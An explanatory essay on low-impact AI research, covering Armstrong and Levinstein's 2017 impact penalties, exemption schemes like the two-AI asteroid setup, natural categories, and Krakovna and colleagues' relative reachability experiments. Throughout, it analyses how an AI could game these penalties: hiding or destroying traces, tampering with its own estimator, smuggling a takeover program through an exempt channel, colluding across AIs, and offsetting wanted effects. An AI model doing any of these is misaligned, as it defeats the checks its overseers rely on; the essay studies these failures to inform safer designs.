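An AI that rebuilds the planet leaves traces everywhere, so a billionth of the data might be enough to reveal it, giving a score of 0.000000001. A careful AI might score 0.3. The score is higher for AIs that are harder to detect, but the paper uses it as a penalty for the AI to minimize, so the formula as written gives the AI an incentive to be easy to detect.

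Subtracting the score from 1 gives larger penalties to AIs with larger effects, with 0.7 for the careful AI and nearly 1 for the one that rebuilds the planet. But the penalty is almost the same for an AI that could be detected from a billionth of the data as for one that would require a millionth. Taking the negative base-10 logarithm of the score instead gives these two AIs penalties of 9 and 6, and the careful AI about 0.5. An AI that stays hidden even from someone with all the data never reaches the threshold, so the designers would have to set its penalty to zero by hand.

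Averages of ratios can also be misleading. In *Low impact*, Yudkowsky recalls a proposed penalty whose denominator could get very close to zero, so the AI would have spent all its effort on tiny chances of enormous penalties. Here the average ratio only has to cross a threshold, but one rare trace can push it across. Suppose one sample in a thousand would include a letter that is 100,000 times as likely given X. That letter alone adds 100 to the average, so the AI counts as detected even if the other 999 samples reveal nothing, and it therefore has a reason to find the letter and burn it.

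This measure can also leave out harms that no longer have detectable traces. If an AI had killed the forgotten Londoner, nobody could detect the killing today, so the measured impact would be zero.

### Comparing only the shapes

The measures so far depend on a choice of variables, utility functions or date. Armstrong and Levinstein also consider comparing the two probability distributions without looking at what the worlds contain. With no AI or a low-impact one, the future could go in many directions, so the probability is widely spread. A powerful AI would steer toward the few futures that suit its goal. The designers could compare the averages, spreads and peaks of the two distributions. Some of these depend on how far apart two worlds are, so Armstrong and Levinstein want them to stay similar under many natural ways of measuring that distance.

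Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an AI might produce a distribution that looks similar but is highly optimized for its goal. The comparison can fail even if the AI doesn't do this. In the Dhaka example, the probability is spread evenly over 524,288 cells both before and after the AI kills everyone. The highest probability and the uncertainty about which cell will occur are therefore the same, so comparing these features shows no difference.

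The usual way to compare two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each world, it multiplies the probability under one distribution by the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then adds up the results. A world in which the start signal fails has some probability given ¬X but none given X, so the ratio divides by zero and the total is infinite. This happens whatever the AI does, so the divergence can't distinguish an idle AI from one that conquers the world.

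In 2012 Armstrong considered instead measuring the difference by the length of the shortest description of one distribution for someone who already knew the other. But that description might just be the AI's source code and a statement that it ran, which could be short even for a very destructive AI.

The 2017 paper suggests bounded Bregman divergences, a family of measures with an upper limit, but leaves open whether they would work. An upper limit prevents infinite values but doesn't guarantee a useful answer. For example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of Kullback–Leibler, always equals log 2 when two distributions don't overlap, as a worked example in *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) illustrates. The distributions over exact worlds given X and given ¬X never overlap, so every plan would score log 2.

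Grouping worlds into cells avoids that, but some bounded measures are then close to zero even for a disaster. One simple Bregman divergence is the sum of the squared differences between probabilities. For killing everyone in the Dhaka example, it is about 0.0000038, hardly better than the maximum. The square root of that sum is the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, note that two distributions over n outcomes can have no outcome in common and still be only about 1/√n apart by this distance.

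Taylor (2016), in an agenda for AI safety research, suggests the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. It treats probability as a pile of earth and multiplies the amount moved by how far it has to go. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) compares a distribution with all its probability at 0 to one with all of it at 10. The earth mover's distance between them is 10, while a measure based on overlap might not distinguish this gap from a gap of 1.

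If the distance between two cells is the number of variables on which they differ, painting the bench scores 1 and a plan certain to reverse a thousand variables scores 1,000, so additional variables strengthen the penalty. But wanted effects also add to the penalty. In Taylor's example, an AI that builds a house might reduce its penalty by preventing the owner from moving in.

### Planets and people

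The earth mover's distance requires the designers to decide how far apart any two worlds are. Naiff and Goel report an argument by Armstrong against relying on the obvious physical measure, which is how much mass has moved and how far. If an AI realized that its actions had slightly unbalanced the Earth and would significantly shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years, killing every human would be a trivial impact compared with the movement of that much mass.

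The Earth weighs roughly fifteen trillion times as much as all living people together, so if an AI could steady the orbits by killing everyone, doing so would lower its penalty. Ignoring unforeseeable effects doesn't help, because in this example the AI can estimate the shift.

Naiff and Goel conclude that designers have to specify which features of the world matter to people. That removes some of the appeal of penalizing change, which was meant to avoid listing everything people value. But a list of variables can be much cruder than a list of harms, because it can leave out a harm if it includes something the harm would disturb. Naiff and Goel give the example of the moon disappearing, which would count as a large impact because of its effects on things people care about, even if nobody cared about the moon itself. They also expect people to agree more about the size of a change than about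 its value. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful.

### An AI that calculates its own penalty

All these measures use the AI's own probability estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about an AI that can modify the part of itself that makes these estimates. If it made each event appear as likely given X as given ¬X, the largest difference between cells would be zero for any plan, including one that kills everyone.

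There is an argument that the AI wouldn't modify itself this way. It would first use its present estimates to predict what its modified self would do, and if they showed that the modified AI would transform the world, the change itself would carry a large penalty. The authors don't find this fully reassuring, because it depends on exactly how the designers define the penalty. If they define it as whatever number a particular box produces, the AI can tamper with the box. Even if they protect the estimator, the AI might alter the process that prepares the estimator's inputs. The authors also worry more generally that an agent whose goal isn't a utility function will tend to change that goal if it can, and the penalty isn't a utility function.

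Naiff and Goel compare this to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. They think the incentive is stronger here because an agent has other reasons to alter its model of the world, which it uses to pursue all its goals. Even without tampering, an agent that improves its model might change what counts as a small impact in ways that no longer match human judgment. In 2023 they knew of little research on how either problem affects impact penalties.

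## How the 2017 paper lets a wanted effect through

Deflecting an asteroid changes the world a great deal, so a strict enough penalty would prevent an AI from doing it. Even a small success can have large foreseeable effects once people hear about it, so Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a low-impact AI may be unable to do anything useful. Lowering the penalty's weight λ until the AI acts might then take it straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

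Designers can't list all the harms they want to prevent, but they usually have a much clearer idea of what they want the AI to achieve. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose several ways of exempting the wanted effect from the penalty. These methods could also prevent offsetting, which Lindner and colleagues attribute to the penalty counting wanted consequences that the reward leaves out.

### Exempting the message

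In his 2013 post *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong imagines a comet heading for Earth and a giant laser on the moon that could vaporize it, but nobody has enough data to aim the laser. A superintelligent AI that could go anywhere and do almost anything supplies the coordinates, then turns itself off. To get this behavior, Armstrong lets one output, such as the signal on a particular wire, affect the future without penalty.

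The 2017 paper writes O for the message and takes it as given on both sides of the comparison:

d = max over cells C of |P(C | X, O) − P(C | ¬X, O)|

The AI now compares the world in which it ran and sent the message with one in which it never started but the same message went out anyway. Something else must therefore be able to produce the message. In the 2013 version, a noisy gas sends random signals down the wire if the AI fails to start. The gas will almost never produce the right coordinates, but the formula only requires that it be possible.

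Suppose the comet is certain not to hit Earth if the laser fires at the right coordinates, and certain to hit otherwise. The cells record whether the comet hits and whether an AI takes over the world.

| Plan | Deviation, message not exempt | Deviation, message exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Send the coordinates and stop | 1 | 0 |
| Send the coordinates, then escape and take over | 1 | 1 |
| Send the coordinates with a hidden program that takes over | 1 | 0 |

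With the exemption, the AI has no reason to undo the rescue. Earth survives in both worlds, so steering another comet into it would make the two worlds differ. Similarly, if the message were a cure for cancer, death rates would fall in both worlds, and an AI that killed people to restore the old rate would increase its penalty.

But the penalty also doesn't apply to the hidden program, because the program would take over whether the AI or the gas had sent it. Armstrong told a commenter that the output channel was "intrinsically unsafe" and needed other precautions. Limiting the message to a few numbers leaves little room for a program, but the numbers can still do damage. One commenter gave the example of coordinates that would only shrink the comet and redirect it onto a city.

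Another commenter asked how this was better than sealing the AI in a box with a single wire. Armstrong conceded there was little difference for the moment. But unlike a box, the penalty also covers exits the designers have overlooked, such as sound or radio waves from the computer.

The exemption also requires the AI to reason about a very unlikely event. A random source has about a 1 in 10²⁴¹ chance of producing a given 100-byte message, roughly the length of a sentence. Daniel Dewey noticed that if such a message appeared after the start signal had failed, the best explanation would be that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had switched the AI on, so the baseline would contain the AI after all. Armstrong's 2013 formula therefore specifies that the gas produced the message, a detail that the 2017 formulas omit. A commenter replied that the AI might still conclude that aliens had manipulated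 the gas, since that is far more likely than 1 in 10²⁴¹. The commenter suggested keeping messages very short, if necessary by asking for one bit at a time.

Everything the AI does outside the channel still counts as impact, so it can gain by hiding or undoing its effects there. One commenter imagined an AI that ran amok for 49 years and spent the last year putting everything back before the 50-year comparison. Someone replied that it would also have to replace the light that had already left Earth.

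In *Low impact*, Yudkowsky considers a broader exemption for everything that follows from completing the task. An AI told to paint all cars pink might use self-replicating pink nanomachines. Drivers would notice that their cars were pink, and the nanomachines would spread across the countryside. Both effects follow from the paint job, and it is hard to exempt only the first without saying which consequences are bad. One possible distinction he raises is that most ways of painting a car lead people to notice it, while only a few release nanomachines.

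### Comparing with a lucky guess

Armstrong and Levinstein's next proposal also relies on how a result would normally come about. The designers put a stand-in in the box with the AI, perhaps a person, a chatbot or a simulation of a human brain. If the AI doesn't start, the stand-in answers, so a sensible message no longer reveals that the AI ran. With nothing more than this, a low-impact AI would imitate the stand-in perfectly and be no more useful. The designers therefore commit to making an announcement, A, if the advice turns out well, and the formula takes A as given instead of the message:

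d = max over cells C of |P(C | X, A) − P(C | ¬X, A)|

The paper's example first appeared in Armstrong's *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (2015). The AI names one of a thousand stocks, and if it doesn't start, a random process names one instead. After a year, the owners announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The random process succeeds with probability 1/1000, while an AI that could predict the winner almost perfectly would succeed with probability close to 1. That thousandfold difference doesn't add to the penalty, because the formula compares only the worlds in which the choice succeeded, and there the owners hold the best stock whether the AI or the random process chose it. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes likely something that could have happened anyway.

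The AI could also succeed by naming any stock and ruining the other 999 companies. The deviation would then be close to 1, because the other companies are usually still in business when a random pick wins. The lucky world is a good comparison because it is ordinary apart from one fortunate choice, and the AI has to leave the actual world looking much the same.

The announcement would be dangerous as a goal, because an AI told to bring it about might force the owners to make it. The paper uses the announcement only to identify success in a world without the AI, where nobody is forcing the owners.

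This method removes the AI's incentive to take the owners' money away again, because the owners are equally rich in the baseline. It also allows the normal consequences of their wealth without anyone having to list them. If A were the announcement that all cars were pink, someone would have used ordinary paint in nearly all the lucky worlds, so using nanomachines would count as a deviation.

However, the AI may be penalized for doing better than chance. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI shutting down a nuclear power plant, which people would want to err on the side of preventing a radiation leak rather than aim for a typical outcome. Suppose A is the announcement that the plant has closed, and half of ordinary closures cause a leak. An AI that reliably prevents leaks then has a deviation of 0.5, and letting some radiation escape would reduce that deviation.

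The stand-in has to be more capable if the advice is longer than the name of a stock. In *The AI, the best human advisor*, another of Armstrong's 2015 posts, a simulated human brain has three weeks to think and a 0.1% chance of giving advice that earns ten million dollars within a year. The AI has to send something that this simulated person might have written. Armstrong argues that this rules out code for taking over the world, which a human would be very unlikely to produce in three weeks, but the exempt channel doesn't restrict messages in this way.

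A commenter on that post warned that rarer results leave more room for harm. Suppose the simulated adviser has a 0.1% chance of earning the ten million honestly and a 0.001% chance of earning it by causing a market crash. About 1% of the lucky worlds then contain a crash, so an AI that causes one has a deviation of about 0.99. If the target is instead ten billion dollars, and the honest chance falls to 0.00001% while the chance of succeeding through a crash stays the same, about 99% of the lucky worlds contain a crash, and an honest AI has a deviation of about 0.99.

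Armstrong suggested using only results with a probability above about one in ten thousand. This threshold excludes anything only a very capable AI could achieve.

Christiano, commenting on the stock-picking post, was not optimistic about using this method to prevent side effects and proposed a more direct design. The operators use the AI's output 96% of the time. In 1% of cases they leave the AI off, and in another 1% they run it and shred the output. In the remaining 2%, an evaluator sees either the AI's output or a human's before the operators shred both. The AI is penalized if a hypothetical observer could tell the two 1% cases apart, or if the evaluator can tell whose output it is. A human has to write an answer only occasionally, and nobody has to sit in a box.

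### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong wrote in *High impact from low impact* (2015) that a special output channel "feels like cheating". He proposed dividing the job between two AIs instead. In the 2017 version, the AIs, Alice and Bob, have to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice has to output the correct x-coordinate and Bob the correct y-coordinate. Each has its own noisy start signal, and each one's objective covers only worlds in which the other is off.

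If Bob is off, nobody supplies the correct y-coordinate, so the laser will miss no matter what Alice outputs. Outputting the correct x-coordinate therefore has almost no impact in the worlds that count in Alice's objective, and it earns the task reward, so Alice outputs it. Bob outputs the correct y-coordinate for the same reason. Both start signals almost always get through, so the laser receives both coordinates and destroys the asteroid.

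Alice doesn't have to believe that Bob is off. Another of Armstrong's posts, *Utility vs Probability*, shows that multiplying an AI's utility in certain worlds can affect its choices in the same way as changing the probability it assigns to those worlds. Suppose Alice is 99.9% sure that Bob is on. The correct coordinate earns 1, saving the Earth counts as a deviation of 1, and λ is 5. Sending the coordinate scores 1 − 5 = −4 if Bob is on and 1 if Bob is off, so the expected score is 0.999 × (−4) + 0.001 × 1 = −3.995. Silence scores 0, so Alice stays silent. If the designers multiply Alice's utility by zero in every world where Bob is on, the expected score for sending the coordinate rises to 0.001, and Alice sends it.

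Most tasks don't divide into two coordinates, but one commenter found a way to split a yes-or-no question. The designers choose an unimportant second question that AIs can answer and people can't. Alice reports whether the two answers are the same, and Bob reports the answer to the second question. People can't learn anything about the first question from either report alone, but they can work out its answer from both.

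Commenters on the 2015 post objected that this amounted to outsmarting the AI. One asked why the designers would need two coordinates if they could already make an AI act on a false assumption. Armstrong replied that "deflect the meteor without undue impact" is hard to define, while low impact and a false belief are each easier to define, and combining them avoids the harder task.

A more serious objection is that Alice is penalized only for her impact on a world that is about to end. A commenter imagined an AI that starts a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, and sells only to people who won't want their money back before the asteroid arrives. The scheme has almost no impact if the asteroid hits, but if the laser works, the investors survive and lose their savings. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the setup to rule out negative impacts such as an escape, but the penalty gives Alice no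 reason to avoid damage that appears only after the asteroid would have struck.

Alice also has no reason to undo the rescue, because the worlds in which it happens don't count. But any harm Alice does in those worlds doesn't count either, so the arrangement is safe only if Alice does the same thing whether or not Bob is on.

That may work if Alice can only output a number and can't observe Bob. Otherwise, as Armstrong described in *High impact from low impact continued*, Alice could build a robot that supplies the correct coordinate if Bob is off and does something completely different if Bob is on. He tentatively suggested also requiring that a hypothetical superintelligence reading Alice's output could not deduce that Bob mattered to it.

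If Alice and Bob are robots that walk around and aim the laser, they will see each other. Alice will then consider only worlds in which Bob is off but something makes Bob appear to be on. In *The president didn't die* (2015), Armstrong imagines an AI that similarly always assumes the president has died. When it sees evidence that the president is alive, it suspects a conspiracy, and the longer it fails to find the conspirators, the more powerful it assumes they are. If it sees evidence that nobody could fake, it decides that the laws of physics are wrong. Its behavior may be harmless in the world it assumes, but nobody can predict what it will do in the actual one. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the robots' behavior as undefined.

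Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If the designers have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, she wrote, they can build a safe program that only solves mathematical problems. But if the AI has to work out the physics for itself, the "correct" coordinate might affect the world in ways they didn't intend.

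Another reader replied that the example was meant to illustrate how two uncoordinated AIs could minimize their impact, not how to deflect asteroids. This answers Kosoy's first point but not the second. Alice's penalty would cover a coordinate that did damage by itself, but not one that did damage only in combination with Bob's.

### Grue and nuclear war

To work in sight of each other, the robots would need an idea of low impact that still made sense when both were on. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that Alice could derive general concepts, such as "don't take over the world", from the worlds in which Bob is off. Alice would then program a robot with these concepts and send it out to aim the laser.

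*The president didn't die* shows why concepts don't simply carry over from one situation to another. Suppose the designers know that an AI behaves well if the president dies on April 1 and a warmongering vice president takes over. The AI might be following the rule "launch a coup if the vice president becomes president", which would be harmless if the president lived, or the rule "launch a coup on April 2", which would lead to a coup even if the president lived. Both rules lead to the same coup if the president dies, so the AI's good behavior in that case doesn't reveal which one it is following.

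The 2017 paper gives a starker example, the concept "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on". This concept describes a low impact in every world Alice has considered. It looks artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude such concepts.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the difficulty famous with the invented color "grue". In the version in Armstrong's *Green emeralds, grue diamonds*, a grue object is green at certain times, such as by day, and blue at all others. "Bleen" is the reverse. These words seem artificial to us because their definitions depend on the time, but someone who grew up with them would have to define green as "grue by day and bleen by night" and would find green artificial. Armstrong imagines a planet with green suns that never set and a blue sun that does, where diamonds change color every day and "grue"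 is a useful word.

He concluded that whether a category is natural depends on the evidence people expect to find. On Earth, they can learn an object's color without knowing the time, or the time without knowing the color. They almost never learn that something is currently grue without learning either. *Grue, bleen and natural categories* turns this into a test. For a category Z, it uses the ratio

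r = P(day, Z) · P(night, not Z) / [P(day, not Z) · P(night, Z)]

If Z is natural, new evidence shouldn't change r. Suppose a clock gives a 90% chance that it is day, and an object is equally likely to be green or blue. Then r is 1 for both "green" and "grue". If a glimpse of the object raises the chance that it is green to 80%, r stays at (0.72 × 0.02) / (0.18 × 0.08) = 1 for "green" but rises to (0.72 × 0.08) / (0.18 × 0.02) = 16 for "grue". Armstrong measured how much the logarithm of r varies as evidence comes in, but found no principled way to decide how much variation to allow.

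A powerful AI could also change which categories pass. It could make "bleen" easier to observe than "blue" by hiding everything in boxes, smashing the clocks and installing bleen detectors everywhere.

In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015), Armstrong tried to apply the test to the asteroid. The robot's goals could refer only to natural categories whose probability changed by less than a factor of 100 depending on whether the other AI was on. A commenter pointed out that seeing a laser destroy the asteroid is evidence of a correct y-coordinate only if the other AI supplied the x-coordinate. A rule strict enough to exclude the nuclear-war concept might therefore exclude the robot's task too. Armstrong replied that this "might be the fatal flaw".

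He then suggested using the category "the asteroid hits the Earth". A laser that made a collision only ten times less likely would pass, but so would a fiftyfold increase in the chance of nuclear war. He proposed reducing the limit to a factor of two and using an announcement that the asteroid had missed to exempt the deflection.

That exemption comes from the stock example, and the robot needs it for another reason. Someone who extends "low impact" to a world where Bob is on might reasonably conclude that it forbids saving the Earth, and the robot would then aim to miss. General concepts therefore don't remove the incentive to cancel the wanted effect.

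The 2017 paper describes this research as ongoing. Armstrong was still working on the general problem five years later. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP, he discussed how an AI should extend its concepts to unfamiliar situations, such as when an AI that can recognize a hot dog sees a new combination of sausage and bread.

### Many small impacts

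Alice and Bob have a large impact together, although neither has one alone. The designers want this impact, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could also do great harm without any of them exceeding its own limit. A commenter had raised a similar worry about exempt messages in 2013. If designers split a dangerous problem among several AIs to keep each message short, the AIs could collude to send in pieces what one AI could not send alone.

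Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the existence or outputs of the others, and cite *Utility vs Probability* for the method. This may mean that each AI calculates its impact as though the others were off. If so, it would help when two AIs are each ready to take over the other's work, because each would compare its actions with a world in which nobody did the job.

Penalizing each AI's deviation wouldn't help when the harm has a threshold. Suppose a dam fails if a reservoir gains more than 1,000 tons of water, and 2,000 AIs each release one ton into it. Each AI's deviation is zero whether or not it takes the others into account. If it does, it predicts that the dam will fail with or without its own ton, and if it doesn't, it predicts that one ton will do no harm. The asteroid scheme relies on the same kind of threshold, since one correct coordinate achieves nothing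 and two save the Earth.

Armstrong and Levinstein call their proposal a patch and would prefer a proof that no problems remain. They write that people stop patching an idea when they can no longer think of reasons why it is unsafe, which may happen before it is safe.

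## Relative reachability: penalizing lost options

Each of the 2017 exemptions requires designers to identify the wanted effect in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, removed this requirement for some effects by penalizing only lost options. An agent incurs a penalty for breaking a vase, because it can never again reach a state in which the vase is whole, but not for saving one, because it could still break the vase later. In 2019 Krakovna and colleagues revised the paper and renamed it *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

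The paper treats the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices, whereas earlier methods combined them in fixed pairs. One group of methods measured how hard it was for a robot to return to its starting state. Armstrong and Levinstein combined the never-switched-on baseline with a measure that is the same whether the AI causes an event or prevents it. Krakovna and colleagues tried different combinations to find which choices lead to interference and which lead to offsetting.

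### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the easiest to obtain, because the designers only have to record the environment's state when the agent begins. But if the environment changes by itself, this baseline can lead the agent to interfere with those changes.

The inaction baseline is the state that would now hold if the agent had taken only no-ops since the start. Krakovna and colleagues present it as the baseline of the 2017 paper, as do Lindner and colleagues. It closely matches the paper's actual baseline in a gridworld, where nobody reacts to the agent's absence and a simulator can reach a single state by repeating no-ops. Elsewhere the two baselines can differ, as they did for the cleaning robot.

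The reinforcement learning formula subtracts a penalty at every time step, while the 2017 proposals subtract it only once. The inaction baseline therefore gives the agent a stronger incentive to offset lasting effects.

The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive. It is the state that would now hold if the agent had replaced only its latest action with a no-op. Turner and colleagues introduced it for attainable utility preservation, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted it in their 2019 revision.

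The factory robot receives a reward of 10 for building a car, and λ is 0.5. When it finishes the car, the baseline is the state in which it paused just before finishing. The deviation from that baseline is 1, so the penalty is 0.5. If the robot does nothing on the next step, the actual state matches the baseline and the penalty is zero. If it takes the car apart, the baseline is an intact car, so the deviation is again 1 and the robot loses another 0.5. The robot therefore scores 9.5 if it leaves the car alone and 9 if it dismantles it.

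The three baselines can differ widely. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt would fall off the end and break at step 5, but the agent takes it off the belt at step 3 and then does nothing. At step 10, the baselines are:

| Baseline | Assumed history | The vase at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Nothing has changed | Whole, at the start of the belt |
| Inaction | Only no-ops | Broken |
| Stepwise inaction | The agent's real actions up to the last one, then a no-op | Whole, off the belt |

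### Looking ahead with inaction rollouts

A stepwise baseline replaces only the agent's latest action with inaction, so it can hide delayed effects. Suppose an agent moves a vase from a table to a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off the end two steps later and breaks. Just after the move, the vase is whole in both the actual state and the baseline. The agent does nothing for the next two steps, so the actual state and the baseline are identical during that time. The two states therefore never differ in whether the vase is broken.

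The ordinary inaction baseline doesn't have this problem, because the vase stays on the table in that baseline. The stepwise version needs an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows from a state if the agent does nothing from then on. The designers compute one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and compare them at matching steps.

| Steps after the action | Rollout from the actual state | Rollout from the baseline |
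|---|---|---|
| 0 | On the belt | On the table |
| 1 | On the belt | On the table |
| 2 and later | Broken | On the table |

The rollouts reveal the damage before it happens, so the agent incurs the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues include every later step and give step k a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, so the weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, the steps on which the vase is broken have a combined weight of 0.9², or 0.81. If the vase took ten steps to fall, the combined weight would be about 0.35, and if it took fifty, about 0.005. Slow damage therefore adds little to the penalty unless γ is close to 1.

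A rollout is also a poor guide when doing nothing would be disastrous, as it would be for an agent driving a car on a winding road.

### Counting what the agent can still reach

Reachability describes how surely and how soon an agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define it as

Reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from state x to state y. With γ = 0.9, a state that the agent can certainly reach in two steps has a reachability of 0.81. If the best policy reaches it in two steps half the time and otherwise never does, the reachability is 0.405. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

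With γ = 1, the time taken to reach a state no longer matters, and reachability is the highest probability of ever reaching it. This is called undiscounted reachability. If nothing in the environment is random, it is either 1 or 0.

The simplest deviation measure based on this is unreachability:

d(s; b) = 1 − Reach(s; b)

It measures how hard it is to get from the actual state s to the baseline b. Relative reachability considers every state instead of just the baseline:

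d(s; b) = (1/n) · Σ over states y of max(Reach(b; y) − Reach(s; y), 0)

Here n is the number of states. For each state y, the formula computes how reachable y is from the baseline minus how reachable it is from the actual state. It counts any gain in reachability as zero and averages the results over all states.

Setting gains to zero before averaging keeps them from canceling losses. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces a dish of sushi with a vase. The agent may have as much control over its surroundings as before, so a measure of total control would show no loss. Relative reachability still counts every state that contains the sushi as lost.

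Suppose a room contains three vases that nobody can repair. Each is either whole or broken, which gives eight states. If the baseline is the state in which all three are whole, the undiscounted measures are:

| Vases broken | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

Unreachability is the same whether the agent breaks one vase or three, so if its task requires breaking one, the measure gives it no reason to spare the other two. With relative reachability, breaking the other two raises the deviation from 0.5 to 0.875.

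The stepwise baseline partly corrects the unreachability measure, because an agent that breaks three vases in three separate actions then receives a penalty of 1 each time. But a single action that topples a shelf of vases still receives no larger a penalty than one that breaks a single vase.

Relative reachability has its own difficulty with large numbers of side effects. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so breaking k vases produces a deviation of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, regardless of how many vases are in the room. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking one produces a deviation of 0.5, and breaking all of them produces a deviation just under 1. The tenth broken vase adds only about 0.001, so an agent that has already broken nine has little reason to avoid breaking more.

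Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback. In this example, designers could put all the weight on the hundred states in which exactly one vase is whole. Breaking a vase would make one of those states unreachable, so each breakage would add 0.01 to the penalty. But to choose those weights, the designers would have to know beforehand that the vases mattered.

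Naiff and Goel point out that reachability is also a kind of value. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching state y and nothing otherwise. Then Reach(x; y) is the value of state x under that reward. Relative reachability is therefore the average loss in value over a set of reward functions, one for each state. Naiff and Goel place it in the same family as attainable utility preservation, which uses other reward functions and also counts gains.

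### Sushi, Vase and Box

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in three gridworlds, two of which they designed around a conveyor belt.

In Sushi, a belt carries a dish toward a person who will eat it. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. Taking the dish off the belt is interference, and the agent can reach the goal just as quickly without doing it.

In Vase, the agent receives a reward of 50 for taking a vase off the belt before it falls. The episode lasts twenty steps, so the agent has time to collect the reward and then put the vase back, a behavior called offsetting.

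The Box environment comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal with a reward of 50, and each move carries a penalty of 1. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. On a route two moves longer, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still push it back. Pushing it back doesn't restore the starting state, though, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box.

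An agent without a penalty behaves well in Sushi and Vase, so those environments test whether a penalty causes bad behavior. In Box, the unpenalized agent takes the shortest route, so a penalty has to improve its behavior.

In the 2019 version, the agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of each action's estimated value in each state and updates it with experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The researchers repeated each run with 20 random seeds.

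They also tried a range of penalty weights for each combination of penalty and environment, and kept the weight that performed best over the last 100 episodes on a score of desired behavior that the agent never saw. The experiments therefore show whether any of those weights worked, but not that designers could have found a good one without already knowing what the agent should do.

| Baseline | Deviation measure | Interferes in Sushi | Offsets in Vase | Ignores magnitude in Box |
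|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | No | No | Yes |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | Yes | No | No |
| Inaction | Unreachability, undiscounted | No | No | Yes |
| Inaction | Unreachability, discounted | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, undiscounted | No | No | No |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, discounted | No | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | No | No | Yes |
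| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | No | No | No |

With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability makes the agent interfere in Sushi, because all the states with an uneaten dish become unreachable once the person has eaten. Unreachability with the same baseline avoids interference, but "arguably, for the wrong reason", according to *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary on DeepMind's safety research blog. The post explains that the agent can never return to the starting state, so the penalty is always at its maximum and subtracts the same amount for every move.

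The unreachability penalty fails in Box with every baseline. Pushing the box in either direction is irreversible, so both routes get the same penalty and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability distinguishes the routes because once the box is in the corner, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else.

The 2018 version of the paper also tested a measure inspired by Armstrong and Levinstein's lists of variables. The measure added up how far the agent and the object were from their baseline positions. With the inaction baseline, it worked in Sushi but failed in the other two environments. In Vase, an agent with a low penalty weight took the vase off the belt and put it back, while an agent with a high weight never touched it. In Box, the penalty was the same whether the agent pushed the box down or to the right, and none of the weights tested produced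 the safe route.

This was a very small version of the 2017 proposal, with four coordinates instead of millions of variables, and it compared positions instead of probabilities. But adding variables wouldn't remove the incentive to offset in Vase. A whole vase would differ from a broken one on more of them, so the agent would gain more by putting the vase back.

### Why a saved vase leaves nothing to offset

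The inaction baseline usually encourages offsetting, but undiscounted relative reachability avoids it. A simplified version of Vase with three states shows why. The agent has taken the vase off the belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken by now, so the baseline is the broken state, from which the agent can't reach the other two. From the actual state it can reach all three, because it could put the vase back and let it fall. Suppose putting the vase back takes one step and the fall takes two more.

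| State to reach | From the baseline | From the actual state, undiscounted | From the actual state, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase off the belt | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vase on the belt | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

Without discounting, no state is harder to reach than from the baseline, so the deviation is zero. The agent therefore has no penalty to remove and leaves the vase where it is.

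This depends on counting only losses. If gains counted too, the two states that the agent can reach only because it saved the vase would produce a deviation of 2/3. The agent could then remove that deviation by letting the vase break.

It also depends on ignoring time. With γ = 0.9, the reachability of the broken state falls from 1 to 0.73, which gives an average loss of about 0.09. The loss is small but recurs on every remaining step. Moving doesn't reduce the agent's reward in Vase, so the agent does better by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back. The 2018 paper had warned that discounting could cause this behavior in long episodes, and it did in the 2019 experiments.

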